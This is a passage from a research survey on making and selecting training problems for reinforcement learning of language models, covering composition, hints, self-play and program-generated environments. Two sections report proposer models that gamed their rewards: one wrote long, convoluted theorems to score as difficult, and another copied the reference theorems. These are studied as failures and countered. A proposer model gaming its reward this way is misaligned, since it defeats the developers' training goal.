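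A selection method can also look successful because of the model used to test it. *Prompt replay* first compared waiting times between repeats on a 1.5B Qwen2.5-Math model. That model then did at least as well when trained on the same 32 problems at every step as it did with the full set of 13,000. Tests on a model that improves this much with almost any problems cannot show whether a selection method works, so the paper discarded those comparisons and used other models for its main results. Much of the evidence from LIMR, LIFT and *DARE* comes from the same model family.

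Problems selected for one model may not suit another. Rahman and colleagues filtered problems separately for each model, and were left with up to 882 graph problems for a Qwen model but only 256 for a Llama model. A published set of "medium" problems may therefore be too easy or too hard for a different model.

Training settings may not carry over even between versions of one model. The *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* team tuned its reinforcement learning on an early checkpoint, where one recipe raised the AIME 2024 score by about 18%. After supervised training on reasoning, the same recipe brought no gain or made results worse. The team concluded that it had to tune the recipe on the model it intended to train.

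## Making new problems of useful difficulty

Selection helps only while the set still contains problems of useful difficulty. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tracked how quickly these run out when Qwen3-4B-Base trains on about 12,000 MATH problems. The share of problems that the policy solved in all eight rollouts rose from almost zero to more than 50% within 50 steps, then settled at around 75%. At step 250, the policy failed every attempt on about 5% of the problems. Only a fifth of the set, or about 2,400 problems, still produced both correct and incorrect attempts.

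Collecting more problems is expensive. According to *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), building DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 maths problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to make problems that suit the current policy.

### Joining problems the model can already solve

Composition turns two existing problems into a harder one. The two problems might be "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" (24) and "What is the sum of the first 10 positive integers?" (55).

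1. Name the answer to the first problem: "Let X be the number of positive divisors of 360."
2. Replace a number in the second problem with a variable: "What is the sum of the first Y positive integers?"
3. Connect the two: "Y is 14 less than X."

The answer is still 55, so the new problem needs no new answer key. But the policy has to find 24 before it can work out that Y is 10.

If the policy solves the two parts independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and makes no mistake in connecting them, it solves the joined problem with probability p₁p₂. For example, joining two problems that each have a 90% pass rate gives one with an 81% pass rate. The table shows the calculated share of groups of eight rollouts that would be mixed.

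| Pass rate of each part | One problem | Two joined | Three joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 34% | 56% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 90% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 53% | 20% |

Joining therefore helps with easy problems and does harm with hard ones. When Xu and colleagues joined pairs of easy problems, the share of mixed groups rose from 5.5% to 28.8%. When they joined pairs of hard problems, it rose from 29.9% to 52.2%, but the share of problems that the model never solved also rose, from 6.0% to 26.9%.

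Joining pairs of easy problems lowered the pass rate from 99% to 89%, a much larger drop than multiplying the pass rates of the two parts predicts, so the connection itself adds difficulty. Of 40 joined problems that a model failed even though it could solve both parts separately, 22 failed because of the connection, for instance because the model carried over the wrong value.

A 32-billion-parameter language model wrote and checked the joined problems. Of 240,000 candidates, about 199,000 passed its checks. Nobody audited the result systematically, so some invalid problems may remain. The team then trained four Qwen3 base models on each set for the same number of updates. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge.

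| Model | 12,000 original problems | 12,000 joined | 199,000 joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 28.1 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| 8B | 31.2 | 33.6 | 34.9 |
| 14B | 37.5 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| 30B (3B active at a time) | 29.2 | 40.7 | 39.7 |

Training on joined problems worked better for every model than training on the same number of ordinary ones. The 30B model's gain probably overstates the benefit, because that model performed well below the 14B model after ordinary training.

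Placing two problems side by side without connecting them gave the 4B model only 24.8, so the benefit doesn't come from longer prompts. Telling the model the intermediate value gave 28.0, the same as ordinary training. Composition also worked on problems that had stopped being useful. On 7,200 problems that a partly trained 4B model solved every time, sampling up to 32 rollouts in search of a mistake raised the model's average from 22.2 to 22.6, while joining the problems raised it to 24.9 with eight rollouts each.

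### Hints for problems the model rarely solves

A developer can make an overly hard problem easier by putting part of the solution in the prompt. The policy then has less left to solve, and the original answer key still applies.

A hint raises the success rate most when it gives away the step the policy is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the policy gets them right 90%, 90% and 1% of the time, so it solves the problem in 0.8% of attempts. Giving away one of the routine steps raises this only to 0.9%, while giving away the difficult one raises it to 81%. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an earlier method, StepHint, on these grounds. StepHint reveals the solution from the beginning, for example the first half of its steps, so it can give away routine steps and leave the difficult one.

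PieceHint has a stronger language model divide a published solution into steps and score each one by how unexpected it is, how difficult it is to derive, and how much the rest of the solution depends on it. Problems with the lowest pass rates start with the most steps as hints, and easier ones start with none. Each time the policy has practised a problem a set number of times, the training system removes the least valuable hint, until none remain. A policy that always trained with hints might learn to depend on them, which would be a problem because tests never include them.

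On six maths benchmarks, a 1.5B Nemotron model improved from 55.5% to 62.6%, a 1.7B Qwen3 model from 53.4% to 59.2%, and a 1.5B distilled DeepSeek model from 41.9% to 51.2%. These gains reflect both the hints and ordinary reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues also removed problems that the model never solved in its initial attempts, so their results concern problems with a low pass rate and provide little evidence about problems the model cannot solve without help.

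### Writing problems around the model's failures

Composition and hints reuse existing problems, but a language model can also write new ones about whatever the policy gets wrong. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) introduces DiagEvo, which keeps a record of recurring causes of error and writes questions that target them. *D$^2$Evo* (2026) starts from real problems that the current policy solves at a medium rate and uses them as patterns for new questions. It treats the policy's most common answer to each new question as the correct one.

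In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach over a long training run, using a 7B model and 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In each round, the model attempted every theorem eight times. For each one still unproved, a copy of the model wrote a related but simpler theorem, and the model practised on that too. The new theorems need no answer key, because Lean checks any proof and a false theorem remains unproved.

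When the copy that wrote the theorems stayed fixed, the policy proved more of the original theorems than it did with reinforcement learning alone. But the policy soon mastered the kind of theorem the copy tended to write, so the copy produced fewer useful ones.

Showing the copy the unproved theorems as targets was essential. In another run, the team trained the copy to write theorems of suitable difficulty without showing it the unproved ones. It wrote many theorems of that difficulty, but the policy proved no more of the original theorems than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning.

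### Self-play with a proposer and a solver

If a problem-writing model with fixed weights runs out of useful problems, training it alongside the policy might let it produce more. In this self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty. One model can play both roles.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single model and Python. The model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For a program that squares a number and adds 1, the input 3 gives 10. This yields three kinds of task:

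- **Deduction:** predict the output, 10, from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program return 10. Both 3 and −3 are correct, because Python checks the result and not the particular input.
- **Induction:** write the program from examples of inputs and outputs, and from a short description. Python tests it on examples that the solver has not seen.

The system rejects programs that crash, use certain unsafe packages, or return different outputs when run twice. This makes the answers reliable without human work.

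If the solver gets a share s of its attempts right, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This seems to favour the hardest problems that the solver can still solve, but such problems often earn nothing because every attempt fails. With n attempts at a problem with pass rate p, the average of 1 − s is 1 − p. Groups with no correct answer contribute (1 − p)ⁿ to that average, and the rule gives them zero instead. The expected reward is therefore

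$$\mathbb{E}[r] = (1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, this is largest at a pass rate of about 26%. With 64 attempts, it is largest at about 6%, because the solver is then more likely to succeed at least once on a very hard problem.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied self-play to ordinary maths questions, for which no program supplies the answer. Their solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. With p̂ for the share of answers that match the label, the proposer's reward is

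$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The table compares the two rewards. It leaves out R-Zero's repetition penalty and sampling error.

| Pass rate (for R-Zero, agreement with the label) | Absolute Zero, 8 attempts | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
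| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

R-Zero's reward follows the p(1 − p) argument directly, while Absolute Zero's favours somewhat harder problems.

Absolute Zero raised a 7B Qwen coding model's average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. R-Zero trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, one for each role, and raised the solver's maths average from 42.6 to 49.9.

Other versions take their answers from code or web pages. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem together with code that computes the solution, and the solver is given only the description in words. In *WIST* (2026), the proposer writes a question and answer from a web page, and the solver has to answer without the page.

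### How much the proposer's training adds

Much of the improvement can come from practice on problems the model makes itself, even without training the proposer to make good ones. *CompassPlay* (2026) includes a version of Absolute Zero that rewards only the solver. The table shows average accuracy near the end of training for a 7B Qwen coding model.

| Training | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
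| Reward for the solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Reward for difficulty added | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Reward for alignment added instead | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Rewarding the proposer for difficulty added 1.9 points in coding and nothing in maths. The solver-only version was run only once, while the other results are averages over three runs, so small differences are uncertain. R-Zero's results vary with the starting model. An untrained proposer produced about a third of the total maths gain for the 4B model and about two thirds for the 8B model.

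Problems with the same pass rate can teach very different things, and the alignment reward tries to measure this. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to a new problem, and g_ref the same gradient averaged over 32 reference maths problems. A small training step of size η on the new problem reduces the loss on the reference problems by about

$$\eta\, \langle g,\ g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

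The inner product also grows when g is large, so CompassPlay bases the proposer's alignment reward on the cosine of the angle between the two gradients instead. The cosine is 1 when training on the new problem would move the weights in the same direction as training on the reference problems, and 0 when the directions are unrelated. The proposer gets no alignment reward for problems that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong.

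The 1.5-point gain over the difficulty reward in coding is fairly clear, because scores varied little between runs. In maths, the 2.7-point gain is about as large as the variation between runs. A more direct method, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on each group of new problems and measures the improvement. In the CompassPlay team's own implementation of SOAR, 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours, compared with 95 for 200 steps of CompassPlay, and SOAR's final accuracy was lower.

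### Wrong answers and repeated questions

R-Zero's gains did not last at any model size, though larger models took longer to decline. A 0.6B model peaked after the first round, while the 4B model improved for three rounds before its accuracy dropped sharply.

Wrong labels are a plausible cause. If six of ten attempts at a question give 12 and four give the correct answer, 15, the question looks ideal, with 60% agreement, but training rewards the wrong answer and penalises the right one. Such cases become more common as the questions get harder. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, label accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

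But label errors do not fully explain the decline. When labels were checked against answers from Gemini, the 0.6B model started to get worse when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still at its best with 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also narrows the model's range and strengthens its existing biases. Results were worse when one model played both roles: its labels were less accurate from the start, and its performance declined after the first round.

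Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that R-Zero's questions were less varied than they looked. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording within a batch, so a question can repeat another without penalty if the story changes. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits can return as one about cars and wheels, with the same equations. It can also return in a later round, because the penalty covers only the current batch. As training went on, the penalty fell while repetition rose, both within rounds and between them. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) likewise found that R-Zero's proposer stopped producing functionally new questions early on, and that standard measures of diversity did not detect this.

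R-Diverse translates each question into a short program that solves it and compares the programs rather than the wording. It also stores questions from earlier rounds and mixes some of them back into training. After three rounds, the 4B model averaged 50.7 on maths, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. After five rounds, it reached 52.6. Its average on three general reasoning tests was flat between the third and fifth rounds, so the later gains were mostly in maths.

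### Problems that are hard for the wrong reasons

A reliable checker removes the risk of wrong answers but does not ensure that a problem is worth solving. When Bailey and colleagues trained the proposer only for difficulty, it learned to write long, convoluted theorems. After about four million attempted proofs, its theorems increasingly ended in chains of alternatives joined by "or". Eventually more than 80% did, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. The solver could prove more of these theorems, but they helped it less in proving the original ones.

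To prevent this, the team added a third copy of the model as a guide. It scores each new theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity, and the proposer's reward is

$$r = r_{\text{difficulty}} \times r_{\text{guide}}$$

The two scores are multiplied, so a difficult but pointless theorem scores low overall. With the guide, the new theorems stayed close to the originals in length and form. The guide did not learn during training, and the team developed its instructions by reading generated theorems and noting their flaws, so the method still depended on human judgement.

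Rewarding alignment can fail differently, by teaching the proposer to copy the reference. This happened when CompassPlay used a proved theorem as both the proposer's prompt and the reference. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies, often with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original reduced the copying. With this correction, the method used 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove as many target theorems as the difficulty reward did in 150 rounds, though each version was run only once. In the coding experiment, the proposer could not copy the reference problems because it never saw them.

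The solver can also cause self-play to stall. When Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with CISPO, an algorithm that compares rollouts within a group as GRPO does, the solver's attempts quickly lost variety. It then proved most theorems either every time or never, so the proposer received almost no reward and stopped learning, and self-play brought no improvement over CISPO alone. They avoided this by training only on correct proofs of theorems that the solver proved in at most half of its attempts.

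### Programs that generate problems

When a task has simple rules, an ordinary program can write the problems. Zeng and colleagues built 400 such programs, which they call environments. Each has a question template, a generator that fills it in, and a verifier. For sorting, the generator draws random numbers, and the verifier compares the policy's list with the output of a sorting program.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. To make a Sudoku puzzle, the generator hides some cells of a completed grid. The verifier only has to check the rules, so it accepts any valid solution. For calculus, a generator can choose a function, differentiate it and give the policy the derivative to integrate, so the program never has to integrate anything itself.

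Each environment has a difficulty level, such as the length of a list. Training starts at the lowest level. Once the policy succeeds in at least 90% of its attempts at the highest current level, the system adds the next level. It draws problems evenly from a limited range of recent levels, dropping the easiest as it adds harder ones. A 90% threshold is quite high, but the policy passes through all the lower success rates at that level before reaching it.

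The team compared this adaptive version with fixed ranges of difficulty. Policies trained on fixed easy ranges soon ran out of useful problems, and those trained on unsuitable harder ranges learned inefficiently. The adaptive version kept the highest share of mixed groups and gave better accuracy, including on 50 environments held out for testing. Training on more environments also improved results on the held-out ones, so new kinds of task provide a benefit that more examples of existing kinds do not.

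Zeng and colleagues then trained a 1.5B model on all 400 environments. The model had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours, and its progress on a large, varied dataset had levelled off. Training on the environments raised its average score on six maths, code and logic benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing with the old dataset raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute.

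### How the methods compare

| Method | Source of the correct answer | Variety | Main cost | Control of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Existing answer key | Limited by the original problems | Writing and checking by a language model, once | Number of problems joined |
| Hints | Existing answer key | No new problems | Full solutions and a stronger model to divide them | Number and choice of hints |
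| Writing around failures | Proof checker or majority vote | Follows the policy's failures | New problems as the policy improves | Indirect, through the target |
| Self-play with a program as checker | Python or Lean | Wide in principle, but can drift | Training the proposer and testing its problems | Proposer's reward |
| Self-play with majority vote | The solver's most common answer | Tends to repeat the same skills | Training the proposer and answering each question many times | Proposer's reward, distorted by wrong labels |
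| Program-generated tasks | Verifier written for the task | Wide within a task, narrow across tasks | Engineering each environment by hand | Direct setting |

Composition is probably the easiest method to add to an existing maths run, because it needs no change to the training algorithm. Environments give the most precise control over difficulty, but only for tasks that a program can generate and check, which excludes most questions about the world. Self-play could in principle cover more subjects, but it provides no reliable way to check whether an answer is right in open-ended ones such as creative writing.

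### Synthetic and human-written problems

Composition provides the closest comparison with human-written problems, because the numbers of problems and updates were equal. The joined problems worked better, although people had written all their parts. The result therefore shows that recombining human-written problems helps, but it doesn't show that a model can do without them.

The results are closer with fully self-made problems. In R-Zero's test with the 4B model, average scores over ten benchmarks were 45.0 after training on human-written maths problems, 44.3 after training on R-Zero's own questions, and 45.7 after training on a mixture. Using R-Zero first and then training on the human-written problems worked better still, scoring 2.35 points higher than the human-written problems alone. Self-made problems therefore seem more useful as a supplement to human-written ones than as a replacement.

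Absolute Zero averaged 50.4, compared with 44.3 for a model that started from the same Qwen coding model and trained on 22,000 curated coding problems. A model trained on 57,000 human-selected maths problems averaged 48.6, although it did better than Absolute Zero on maths (41.6 against 39.1). With Llama-3.1-8B, training on human-written problems gave a higher score than Absolute Zero (20.5 against 19.2). None of these comparisons matched the amount of training, and Qwen models are known to improve with very little data.

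Zeng and colleagues compared their environments with DeepMath-103K using identical training settings, starting from a 1.5B model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training on the environments gave an average score about 2 points higher, even though the DeepMath problems were designed for mathematical reasoning. The team reports that the environments also cost much less to build, though writing the 400 programs by hand takes considerable expert labour.

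### Whether the gains continue at scale

More synthetic problems of the same kind bring sharply diminishing returns. Increasing the number of joined problems from 12,000 to 199,000 raised the average scores of three of the four Qwen3 models by about a point and lowered the fourth's by a point. When Xu and colleagues made 200,000 combinations from 1,000 original problems, the 4B model scored 28.0, no better than with the 12,000 originals. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of problems, much faster than the variety of skills.

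Making the problems harder in stages worked better. The team trained the 4B model on single problems until it stopped improving, then on pairs, then on triples. The average rose from 28.1 to 34.4 and then 36.4. Part of this gain comes from longer training, but the model had stopped improving before each change, so the new problems evidently restarted progress. Training on triples from the start gave an average of only 29.8, slightly less than training on pairs alone.

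Bailey and colleagues' 200-round run is the best evidence on long self-play. They fitted the same kind of curve, one that levels off, that Khatri and colleagues used for ordinary reinforcement learning. The fitted ceiling for self-play with the guide was 67.1% of the target theorems, about 7 points higher than for reinforcement learning alone. Self-play without the guide had a ceiling of 65.5%, a small difference given that the fitted ceilings varied by up to 1.1 points.

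Self-play also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the reinforcement learning run left unproved. The 7B model eventually proved more theorems than a 671B model from the same family, although it made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and the larger model made four. These figures count theorems from the training set that the model proved at least once, so they do not measure how well it would do on new ones.

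Self-play therefore raised the ceiling in this experiment without removing it. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are well connected and the proposer explores those connections by a suitable random walk. Real proposers drift towards artificially complex theorems instead, so Chen and Li also suggest choosing new theorems to increase diversity.

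A model trained in a closed loop may also run out of things to learn. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use experiments with a coding task to attribute plateaus to loops that produce more data without more learnable information. They recommend bringing in outside material and increasing the model's capacity as training continues. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that training beyond this point acts like self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. If so, another 100,000 questions from the same loop would teach the model little, but new documents, tools or kinds of task could still help.
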